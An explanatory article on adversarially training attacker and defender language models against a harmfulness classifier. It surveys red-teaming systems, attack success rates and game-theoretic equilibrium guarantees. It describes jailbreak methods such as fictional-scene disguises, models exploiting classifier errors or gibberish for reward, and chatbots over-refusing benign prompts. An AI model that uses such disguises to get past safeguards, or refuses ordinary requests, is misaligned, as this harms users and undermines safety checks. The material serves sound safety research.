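# Adversarial training of attacker and defender language models against a harmfulness classifier

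## The attacker, the defender and the harmfulness classifier

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by finding inputs on which it fails and then training it on them. For a chatbot, the failures that matter most here are harmful answers. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding wordings that get an answer anyway. Red teaming, the practice of deliberately searching for such wordings, used to mean paying people to type prompts and note which replies were harmful. That is slow and tests only a small share of possible prompts, and since 2022 researchers have increasingly used a language model to do the searching.

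In the full version of this method, one language model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that get a second model, the defender, to produce harmful output. The defender learns to refuse or deflect those prompts while still answering harmless ones. An automatic judge, the harmfulness classifier, scores each exchange, and both models learn from the score. The classifier may be a guard model, trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe, or a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. Human graders would judge some hard cases better, but a single round of training can need more than a hundred thousand verdicts.

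### One training step

A harmless request can stand in for a dangerous one to illustrate the mechanics. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must never reveal the recipe for the house soup but may answer any other question about cooking.

The step begins with a seed prompt, a direct request for the soup recipe, which the defender would refuse. The attacker rewrites the seed, keeping the aim but changing the wording, perhaps into a request for a scene in a novel where a cook teaches an apprentice to make the soup. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies to it. The classifier then reads the exchange and scores whether the defender revealed the recipe. If it did, the attacker's update makes similar rewrites more likely, and the defender's update makes similar replies less likely. If the defender withheld the recipe, both effects are reversed.

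On its own, this procedure lets both models earn reward without learning the intended behavior. The attacker could switch to a different request that the classifier happens to flag, so many systems add a faithfulness check, which tests whether the rewritten prompt still makes the same request as the seed. The defender could refuse everything and never lose, which benign seeds prevent. The attacker rewrites a harmless question, such as one about leek soup, so that it looks suspicious but stays innocent, and the defender earns its reward by answering.

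A few terms from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and numerical reward, recur from here on. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. Multiplying those probabilities along a whole text $y$ gives the probability of that text after a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A policy is a language model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over the texts it may produce. Sampling means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is why one seed can yield many different rewrites. The reward is the number that a finished text earns, and training changes the model's weights so as to raise the average. If $r(x,y)$ is high when the reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful, an attacker $\pi_A$ that starts from a harmful seed $s$ and faces a defender $\pi_D$ learns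 to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid s),\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Reward alone would let a model wander into any text that scores well, however strange. Most systems therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler),

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty is zero while the two models agree and grows as the model in training favours texts that the reference model would rarely write.

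### Counting failures and refusals

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a method that produces $N$ test prompts aimed at one harmful behaviour. A classifier scores each reply 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not, and the rate is the average score.

Papers calculate attack success rates in different ways, so rates from different papers are seldom safe to compare. The choice of method can affect the rate more than the defence does. In *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried each test request three times, in conversations of three turns. Against their strongest attacker, an ordinary chat model failed on 89% of requests if one unsafe reply in any attempt counted as a failure. Averaged over all replies in the same conversations, the rate was 35%. Mazeika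 and colleagues found that under the string-matching tests common in earlier work, changing the number of tokens the model was allowed to write could shift the rate by up to 30%.

A defender can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every prompt, so the attack success rate must be reported with the compliance rate, the share of benign prompts that the defender answers. Over-refusal, which means refusing benign prompts because they resemble harmful ones, is the main reason the compliance rate falls.

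Three public collections turn up again and again:

- HarmBench measures how often attacks draw out any of 510 listed harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images.
- WildJailbreak, which comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is mainly training material: 262,000 prompts with replies, both harmful and benign, both plain and disguised. Its test portions measure refusal of disguised harmful prompts and compliance with benign look-alikes.
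- XSTest measures over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes safe prompts that ask how to kill a Python process, where to buy a can of coke, and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, so its compliance rate was about 40%, or 62% if partial refusals count as compliance. Removing the system prompt cut outright refusals to 14%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the problem to models reacting to single words instead of to what the sentence asks. Benign seeds are meant to train this out.

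### From a frozen defender to joint training

Three training schedules are common. The first trains an attacker against a frozen defender. The second trains both models in alternating rounds. The third trains them jointly, so both keep changing throughout.

The earliest work trained only the attacker and kept the defender frozen. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write opening questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier, which they had trained on conversations that people wrote to provoke chatbots, judged whether each reply was offensive. When simply prompted for a list of questions, the attacker produced half a million, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised that to over 40% at the weakest KL penalty they tried, but it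 also made the questions much less varied, and 78% of them at that setting contained the word "invisible". The method did not train the chatbot to fix the failures it found, so a trick that worked once went on working, and only the KL penalty discouraged the attacker from repeating it.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the research group Redwood Research to fix the failures that attacks exposed. The system had to continue short stories without injuring any character. A language model proposed sentences and a classifier rejected the injurious ones, so here the attacks targeted the classifier itself. The attackers were mostly people. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful sentences. In the third, the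 contractors had a tool that suggested word swaps. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on everything found so far.

The adversarial rounds raised the average time to find a new failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. On ordinary story completions, though, the filter missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after those rounds. The improvement showed up only when somebody attacked the system, which is a good reason to distrust safety scores from ordinary test data. Attackers could still find failures after the training, but these tended to be less blatant.

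Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, replaced the human attackers with a model and ran the exchange in four rounds. Attacker and defender both started from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and about 1,700 handwritten prompts served to warm up the attacker. One round went like this:

1. The attacker read prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The defender answered the new prompts.
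3. Two reward models, which are networks that score replies, rated each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
4. Prompts whose answers scored low on safety became training examples for the attacker.
5. Answers that scored high on both counts became training examples for the defender.

On a test set of 752 adversarial prompts, the violation rate (the share of replies judged unsafe) fell from 31.4% for a model without this safety training to 4.8% for the defender after round four, a cut of 85%. These figures came from the same safety reward model that had picked the training data. In human ratings, the rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a cut of about half. Both measures show that the defender became safer, but the human figure deserves more weight because neither model had been trained on the raters' judgements.

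By the fourth round, only about a tenth of the attacker's new prompts succeeded. Ge and colleagues stopped there because they could no longer collect enough training data for another round.

Two systems from 2024 also trained in rounds but changed what happened in each round. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024), built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ran three rounds and updated both the attacker and the defender in each. Every round began with 5,000 seed prompts. The attacker rewrote each seed five times and the defender gave five replies to each rewrite, producing 125,000 exchanges for the classifier to label. MART had trained its defender only on good answers, whereas SEAS paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt and trained the defender towards the safe reply and away from the unsafe one. The attacker learned in the same way from prompts that worked and prompts that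 failed.

On the SEAS test set, the share of harmful replies fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Testing each version of the attacker against each version of the defender gives a less encouraging result. The numbers below are attack success rates, also as a share of replies, and version 0 is the model before any rounds.

| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
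| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The last defender resists the first attacker almost completely, but the last attacker, trained for the same number of rounds, still beats it about three times in four. Along the diagonal, where the two models have had equal training, the defender never gets ahead. A defender can therefore have a low score on a fixed test set and still have very little protection against an opponent that has kept learning.

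PAD, the system of Zhou and colleagues, trained both models for two rounds, then only the defender for a third. Each round reused the data from earlier rounds. Unusually, the defender practised judging whether replies were safe and explaining why unsafe ones were unsafe, on the theory that a model that can recognise an unsafe reply will write fewer of them. This seems to have helped, since the average rate of unsafe replies to the second-round attacker fell from 35% for the original model to 12% for the final defender. By a stricter measure, which counts a request as a failure if any attempt produces an unsafe reply, the final defender still failed on 61% of requests.

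In all of these systems, the models train on exchanges that become outdated. The attacker writes a large batch of prompts against one version of the defender, and by the time the defender has learned from them, the attacker has changed. Joint training shortens this delay to about one update because both models are updated in the same run, so the attacker always faces a recent defender.

Fully joint training of large language models arrived in 2025 and 2026, after MART, PAD and SEAS. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both attacker and defender, while AdvGame, the method of *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains two separate models. *MAGIC* also trains an attacker and a defender at the same time. The technique has reached commercial models too. In OpenAI's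 *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacker learned alongside a collection of defenders, and the company then used the trained attacker to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6.

Some methods still train the attacker and defender in turns, but now within a single reinforcement-learning run. *DACE* (2026), from November, updates the attacker first and then the defender, and mixes older attacks with new ones so that the defender does not forget how to handle the older ones.

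## The min-max objective and the payoffs of each player

One optimisation problem underlies most of these systems, whatever their training schedule. The attacker tries to raise the classifier's average score, the defender tries to lower it, and each pays a KL penalty:

$$\min_{\pi_D}\,\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{\substack{s\sim\mathcal{S}\\ x\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid s)\\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}}\left[\,r(s,x,y)\;-\;\beta_A\log\frac{\pi_A(x\mid s)}{\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)}\;+\;\beta_D\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_D^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

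The three lines under the expectation sign $\mathbb{E}$ describe one exchange, in which a seed $s$ is drawn from a collection $\mathcal{S}$, usually half harmful and half benign, the attacker writes a prompt $x$, and the defender writes a reply $y$. The score $r$ measures how badly the defender failed. It is high when the seed and the reply are both harmful, or when the seed is benign and the reply is a refusal, so $r$ depends on $s$ as well as on $x$ and $y$. Each player has its own reference model, $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ or $\pi_D^{\text{ref}}$, and its own penalty weight, $\beta_A$ or $\beta_D$. The two penalties have opposite signs because the attacker maximizes the total and the defender minimizes it.

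The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum gives the attacker that does the most damage to a given defender. The outer minimum then gives the defender for which that damage is smallest.

The defender's penalty has an effect that one can calculate. If the score depended only on the prompt and the reply, the defender's best policy would be

$$\pi_D^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_D^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-r(x,y)/\beta_D\big).$$

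If scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta_D=0.1$, training would reduce the ratio of the probability of a reply that scores 1 to that of a reply that scores 0 by a factor of about 22,000 from its value under the reference model. With $\beta_D=1$, the factor is only 2.7. The probability of the reply that scores 1 never reaches zero, however small $\beta_D$ is.

Keeping the attacker's prompts close to readable text makes the search easier but narrows the range of attacks the defender learns to resist. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the AdvGame paper, openly accepts this limit. It targets attacks in natural language and leaves strings of unreadable characters to filters that flag improbable text.

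Taken literally, the single formula also lets each player gain from the other's penalty. The attacker would gain by finding prompts on which the defender has drifted far from its reference model, whether or not the reply is harmful. AdvGame avoids this by giving each model a separate objective, its own reward minus its own penalty. The penalties then no longer cancel, so one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The game is therefore only approximately zero-sum, even if the two rewards are exact opposites.

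### What the problem inherits from image models

The nested minimum and maximum came into deep learning through image classifiers, which a change too small for a person to notice can fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training a classifier on the worst such change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,v)\Big].$$

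Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $u$ for an image stored as a list of numbers, $v$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the network gets the label wrong. The perturbation $\delta$ must come from an allowed set $\Delta$. In the experiments, no pixel could change by more than a small fixed amount. Attacking the network means solving the inner problem, and training it means solving the outer one. If the loss is small for every perturbation in $\Delta$, no allowed attack can succeed.

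That guarantee is useful only if somebody can find the inner maximum, or come close. Mądry and colleagues searched for it by repeatedly changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the loss, and moving the image back into the allowed set whenever it left. For each of five test images, they ran this search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, which suggests that there are rarely much higher losses that gradient methods would fail to find. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly. For small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

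Text has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning, so distance from the seed is a poor guide to which rewrites to allow. The faithfulness check has to decide that in place of $\Delta$, and it is usually a language model, which can be wrong. A photograph of a cat also keeps its correct label when its pixels change slightly, but nobody knows in advance whether a new reply to a new prompt is harmful.

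The attacker is also a weaker searcher than its counterpart in adversarial training on images, where the maximum is inside the expectation and the search starts afresh for every image. A language-model attacker uses one set of weights to attack every seed. This would lose nothing if the attacker could represent any policy, but a real attacker will miss some of the worst prompts. Its average score is therefore a lower bound on the damage the best possible attacker could do.

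The idea of training the opponent as a second network comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to produce realistic data. A generator turns random noise into data such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the networks to a counterfeiter and the police. It gives the main disadvantage of GANs as the need to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own, which is harder than minimising a single loss.

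In a GAN, the discriminator is the generator's opponent and also scores its output. The discriminator's training labels are automatically correct because each image's source is known, and when the generator exploits an error, the discriminator's next updates can correct it. Attacker and defender language models are instead scored by a separate harmfulness classifier, which has no automatic source of correct labels and usually keeps the same weights for the whole run. Fixed weights give both models a stable target, but they also leave any mistake the classifier makes exploitable throughout training.

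### Who moves first

The order of "min" and "max" matters because the inner player chooses after seeing the outer player's choice. In the restaurant chatbot example, suppose the attacker has two disguises for the soup request and the defender can watch for only one. If the defender chooses first, the attacker uses the other disguise and the score is 1. If the attacker chooses first, the defender watches for that disguise and the score is 0. If they choose at the same time, each does best to pick at random, and the average score is one half.

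Game theorists call a game with a leader, who commits, and a follower, who observes and then responds, a Stackelberg game. In any game where one player wants a score low and the other wants it high,

$$\max_{\pi_A}\min_{\pi_D}\;\le\;\min_{\pi_D}\max_{\pi_A},$$

so the defender never does worse by being the follower.

For chatbots, the order of the texts is separate from the order of the policies. The defender always reads the prompt before replying, but a policy is a rule that covers every prompt. A defender with unlimited capacity would watch for both disguises, and its best reply to each prompt would be the same whichever attacker it faced, so it would not matter which policy came first. The AdvGame paper (Paulus et al.) uses this property to characterise its game's equilibrium, splitting the defender's problem into a separate problem for each prompt.

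Unlike this ideal defender, a real defender does not see the seed, so it has to guess from the prompt whether the original request was harmful. Suppose an ambiguous prompt comes from a harmful seed seven times in ten, and either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.7 for answering and 0.3 for refusing. If the attacker changed its policy so that the prompt usually came from benign seeds, answering would become the better reply, so the defender would benefit from knowing the attacker's policy.

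If both players can randomise freely over a finite set of texts, the min-max and max-min values are equal even when the seeds are hidden. The average score is then linear in each player's probabilities, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) could not apply this theorem directly to a GAN-type game in which the discriminator's outputs are unbounded, so it used a more general version by Fan.

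More seriously, training departs from the theorems by adjusting weights rather than a table of probabilities. Changing the weights to improve one reply alters many others, and the problem loses the convexity the theorems require. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives the same warning about GANs. So with real networks, it can matter which player commits first.

Papers on attacker and defender models differ in how they order the two players in the min-max objective. Liu and colleagues put the attacker on the outside and the defender on the inside, although their theory concerns a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side commits first. *MAGIC* makes the attacker the leader. Its solution concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the defender to give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send.

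Han and Zhu (2025) reverse the roles in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. Their defender leads by committing to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing a follow-up. They study conversations of several turns, where a reply that is safe in itself may still help the attacker. In their example, a chatbot steers a suspicious role-play request towards a safer subject, and the attacker builds the next prompt on that answer. The disagreement with *MAGIC* is smaller than it looks, because prompts and replies alternate in both papers. *MAGIC* counts a round from the prompt, while Han and Zhu count it from the reply.

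The formula at the head of this section has the policies in the right order for a chatbot already in public use. The developer fixes the defender's policy by releasing the model, and attackers can then study it for weaknesses and adapt. In joint training, both models keep updating against each other's latest version and can end up cycling through the same strategies.

### Zero-sum or swapped payoffs

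Liu and colleagues score each of the defender's replies on two things. The defender gains a fixed amount if the reply is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total. *MAGIC* uses the same two parts, and both systems add a few rewards that are not zero-sum, such as a bonus for correctly formatted output.

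Paulus and colleagues argue that setting the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's makes the attacker's task too easy. The defender is meant to comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. Gibberish fails at both tasks, so the attacker can win by confusing the defender into producing it, without ever finding a prompt that elicits harmful content. They expect such a game to end far from a useful equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

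The alternative is to swap the criteria, so that the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. To succeed, the attacker has to make a harmful request look benign or a benign request look harmful. It cannot succeed by changing the request itself, because a prompt that fails the faithfulness check always loses to one that passes.

The table below illustrates the argument with scores of 1 for a reply that meets a criterion and 0 for one that does not. These scores are a simplification, because AdvGame's judge compares pairs of replies and gives no absolute scores.

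| Outcome | Seed | Defender, either game | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe deflection | harmful | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign answer | benign | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero-sum scoring gives the attacker the same payoff for gibberish as for harmful compliance, while swapped scoring gives it a payoff no higher than for a failed attack. This is the only difference between the two attacker columns that affects incentives, because adding 1 to every zero-sum entry leaves both players' incentives unchanged and makes the columns identical except in the last row. The swap makes gibberish bad for both players, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

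GANs went through a similar change for another reason. In the zero-sum version, the generator minimises the log-probability that the discriminator is right about its images. When the discriminator confidently rejects all of those images, that quantity hardly responds to small changes in the generator, so the generator stops learning while it is losing. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains the usual remedy, which is to have the generator maximise the log-probability that the discriminator is wrong. The generator is still trained to fool the discriminator, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

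How far the gibberish argument applies to existing zero-sum systems depends on how they score a reply. If both of Liu and colleagues' amounts are set to 1, and their classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, then on a harmful seed the attacker gets 2 for harmful compliance, 0 for gibberish and −2 for a refusal. The attacker therefore does better with gibberish than with a refusal, and may settle for it if harmful compliance is hard to obtain. On a benign seed the problem shifts to the defender, which gets the full 2 for gibberish, the same as for a proper answer, and so has too little reason to avoid it.

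A zero-sum game can also remove the attacker's incentive to write gibberish. Han and Zhu give the attacker 1 for a successful attack and 0 for anything else, and the defender −1 and 0, so the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. But their defender loses nothing by blocking every prompt. If the defender's score also rewards useful replies, the incentive returns, because a zero-sum attacker then gains by spoiling those replies.

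Zero-sum scoring is simple because one set of verdicts serves both models, with the sign reversed for the attacker. It also supports a theorem that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The extra rewards for format and faithfulness are not zero-sum, but Liu and colleagues argue that they act as constraints on which policies the players may use, and that the game within those constraints remains zero-sum. This equivalence is exact only if the penalty for breaking a constraint is infinite. With finite penalties, the solution is an approximation that improves as the penalties grow.

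The theorem is a weaker reason to prefer zero-sum payoffs than it first appears, because the version in *MAGIC* relies only on the defender's payoff and would hold for any attacker payoff. Paulus and colleagues report better results than Liu and colleagues' system, but AdvGame also differs in using separate weights and a different kind of judge, and none of their ablations (tests that change one component at a time) changes the payoff alone. *MAGIC* kept a zero-sum core with separate weights, and cut the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, as scored by the same classifier that supplied its training reward. Zero-sum payoffs evidently do not prevent large gains on a fixed test set, but it is unknown whether swapped payoffs would have done better there.

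## What an equilibrium of the game guarantees

The main theoretical case for training attacker and defender together is a theorem by Liu and colleagues, which states that if their zero-sum game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. No finite test set can establish this. The proof is short, but it needs four premises, and real training fully meets only one of them.

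### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified game without seeds. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the defender writes a reply $y$, and the classifier gives the defender a payoff $u(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. Unlike the failure score $r$ used earlier, a high $u$ is good for the defender. Unsafe replies earn −1 and safe replies earn 0 or more. A plain refusal earns exactly 0 on every prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker's payoff is $-u$. If $\pi_D^*(x)$ is the equilibrium defender's reply to $x$, the theorem is that

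$$u\big(x,\pi_D^*(x)\big)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$.

1. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time, which would hold the defender's average payoff to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the defender's average must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse every prompt and average 0.
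3. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the two policies were not an equilibrium.

This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but chatbots usually sample their replies. With sampling, the argument only shows that the average payoff on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker's usual prompts already limit the defender to a payoff of 0, and the attacker never sends a certain cooking question that has a helpful reply worth 1. A defender that gives this reply half the time and a harmful reply worth -1 the other half also averages 0 on the question. The attacker gains nothing by asking it, so this is still an equilibrium.

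*MAGIC* closes this gap with its subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to each prompt separately. A refusal is always worth at least 0, so every reply the defender gives with nonzero probability must also be worth at least 0. The difference matters because users can resend a prompt, and a harmful reply with a 1% chance per try has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries.

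### Testing the premises

The proof relies on these premises:

- The classifier recognises every harmful reply as unsafe.
- The attacker can send any prompt.
- The defender always has a safe reply available, such as a refusal.
- Training actually reaches an equilibrium.

"Safe" in the theorem means only that the classifier gives the reply a score of 0 or more. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful reply, the defender can still give such replies at equilibrium. A stronger attacker would not fix this, because a harmful reply that the classifier misses counts as a win for the defender, so the attacker is not rewarded for eliciting one. The guarantee also depends on which replies the developer counts as harmful. *MAGIC* uses a stricter standard that includes replies its guard model labels "controversial".

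The second premise fails in a more gradual way. In the proof, the attacker switches to $x_0$ at no cost, but a KL penalty puts a price on the switch. Let $B$ be the set of prompts on which the defender fails, and let $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(B\mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker's reference model writes one of them from the seed $s$. An attacker that sends only prompts from $B$ pays a penalty of at least $\beta_A\log\big(1/\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(B\mid s)\big)$. Under the theorem's payoffs, it gains 1 compared with sending prompts that the defender refuses. The switch can therefore pay only if

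$$\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(B\mid s)\;>\;e^{-1/\beta_A}.$$

Liu and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.01, so the threshold is $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. A 50-token prompt would meet it if the reference model gave each token a probability of about 14%. A string of 50 random tokens would fall far below it, with a probability of $10^{-250}$ if all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 1 in 22,000, which would exclude many readable prompts too.

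The penalty also has a theoretical benefit. The best penalised attacker gives some probability, however small, to every prompt that its reference model could write, so an exact equilibrium requires the defender to reply well to all of them. In practice, most of these prompts never come up. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds and had the attacker rewrite half of them once each, so it tried about 13,000 prompts. If the attacker writes a prompt with probability $10^{-40}$, failing on it barely reduces the defender's expected reward, and training will not correct the failure.

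The third premise is the easiest to meet because a chatbot can decline any request. The defender's KL penalty still leaves some probability of harmful replies, but at a weight of 0.01 the risk is negligible.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *MAGIC* calls an exact solution generally intractable for large language models and approximates it by updating the two players in turn. An approximate equilibrium would still limit harmful replies. Suppose that neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The defender's average payoff is then at least $-\varepsilon$, because refusing everything would earn 0. The attacker cannot lower that average by more than another $\varepsilon$ by switching to any single prompt, so the expected payoff on every prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$. If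 safe replies all earn 0, the chance of a harmful reply is at most $2\varepsilon$. However, measuring $\varepsilon$ requires finding the best possible attack on the defender, which nobody knows how to do.

A failed test can at least show that training has not reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues found that the share of harmless replies to the defender's own attacker settled near 100%, and took this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe equilibrium. But their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave harmful replies to 49% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 86% before training. WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the training signal, also scored this test, so its mistakes cannot explain the result. An attacker that sent those prompts would have done better than the trained one, so the trained attacker and defender were not at an equilibrium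 of the theorem's game.

### A defender that always refuses

Even if all four premises held, the defender could be useless. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) adopt the theorem's payoffs in *The Attacker in the Mirror* and show that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy the theorem just as well as an ideal defender. They separately object to giving both players the same weights.

Here, a prompt is malicious if no reply to it is worth more than a refusal. A defender that always refuses earns 0 against an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, and no defender can do better against this attacker. The attacker cannot lower that payoff by sending other prompts, so the two are at equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe reply to all others, also earns 0 against this attacker. The attacker would do worse by sending an ordinary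 request, because the defender would earn a positive payoff for answering it, so this pair is also an equilibrium.

The two defenders respond differently only to ordinary requests, which this attacker never sends. Their average payoffs are therefore identical, so the training signal does not favour the useful one.

For the always-refuse case, La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers that stay close to a reference policy aimed at malicious prompts. They measure closeness by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving the attacker by a distance $\delta$ changes the defender's average payoff by at most $2\delta$. That bound alone does not rule out a small gain from answering, so they also require that no defender can earn a positive average payoff against the attacker.

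Staying close to a reference policy makes such an attacker more realistic, but the equilibrium does not require it, since an attacker that always sends the same malicious prompt would also suffice. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies harmful requests spread over a sequence of prompts, proves a similar result without requiring this closeness. In a game that scores only safety on malicious interactions, a defender that always refuses earns the maximum payoff and is in equilibrium with any attacker that plays a best response.

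Liu and colleagues assume in their theorem that a refusal always earns 0, but their training system, Self-RedTeam, uses the two-part reward described earlier. In the table below, the positive numbers $h$ and $k$ are the sizes of the part for harmfulness and the part for refusing or answering correctly. The classifier labels the attacker's prompt as harmful or benign.

| Defender's reply | Payoff in the theorem | Self-RedTeam, prompt labelled harmful | Self-RedTeam, prompt labelled benign |
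|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | $h+k$ | $h-k$ |
| Harmless answer | 0 to 1 | $h-k$ | $h+k$ |
| Harmful answer | −1 | $-h-k$ | $-h+k$ |

This change removes the always-refuse equilibrium. Under Self-RedTeam's reward, every prompt has a reply that earns the maximum reward, $h+k$. If the defender averaged less than that on some prompt, an unrestricted attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. At an equilibrium, the defender must therefore refuse every prompt labelled harmful and give a harmless answer to every prompt labelled benign.

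A defender that always refuses would lose $2k$ on each benign prompt compared with one that answers, and the attacker cannot keep benign prompts out of training. A quarter of the training prompts are plain benign seeds that go straight to the defender, and another quarter are benign seeds for the attacker to rewrite. The trained Qwen2.5 models still answered at least 96% of disguised benign prompts.

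The objection of La Malfa and colleagues therefore applies to the theorem and to training on malicious prompts alone, but not to Self-RedTeam's actual reward. Even under that reward, if the classifier labels an innocent but suspicious-looking prompt as harmful, refusing it earns the full $h+k$, so the equilibrium defender will refuse it. *MAGIC*'s subgame-perfect equilibrium would exclude the always-refuse defender even under the theorem's payoffs, because an ordinary request has a reply worth more than a refusal. But in training, the defender learns to give that reply only if it sees such requests, so benign seeds are still necessary.

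In Liu and colleagues' constrained version of the game, the defender must not refuse benign queries. But their proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that always refuses, which the constraint rules out. A repaired proof would have to compare the equilibrium defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones. Such a defender exists only if the prompt alone determines whether it is harmful.

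### When the same prompt can come from different seeds

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* makes a stronger claim about its own game, AdvGame: that it has exactly one equilibrium. The argument is that the defender's problem does not depend on the attacker and splits into a separate problem for each prompt. With a KL penalty, each of these problems has a single solution,

$$\pi_D^*(y\mid s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_D^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(s,x,y)/\beta\big),$$

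where $R$ is the defender's reward and $s$ includes the seed's label as harmful or benign. Given this defender, the attacker's problem also has a single solution for each seed.

The trouble is the $s$ on the left-hand side, since the defender in training sees only the prompt. Paulus and colleagues note the mismatch themselves, saying that the trained model has to infer the seed and its label from the prompt. For a defender that sees only $x$, the best policy is

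$$\pi_D(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_D^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\mid x}[R(s,x,y)]/\beta\big),$$

where the expectation is over the seeds that could have led to $x$, weighted by how likely each is. Those weights depend on the attacker, so the defender's problem does too.

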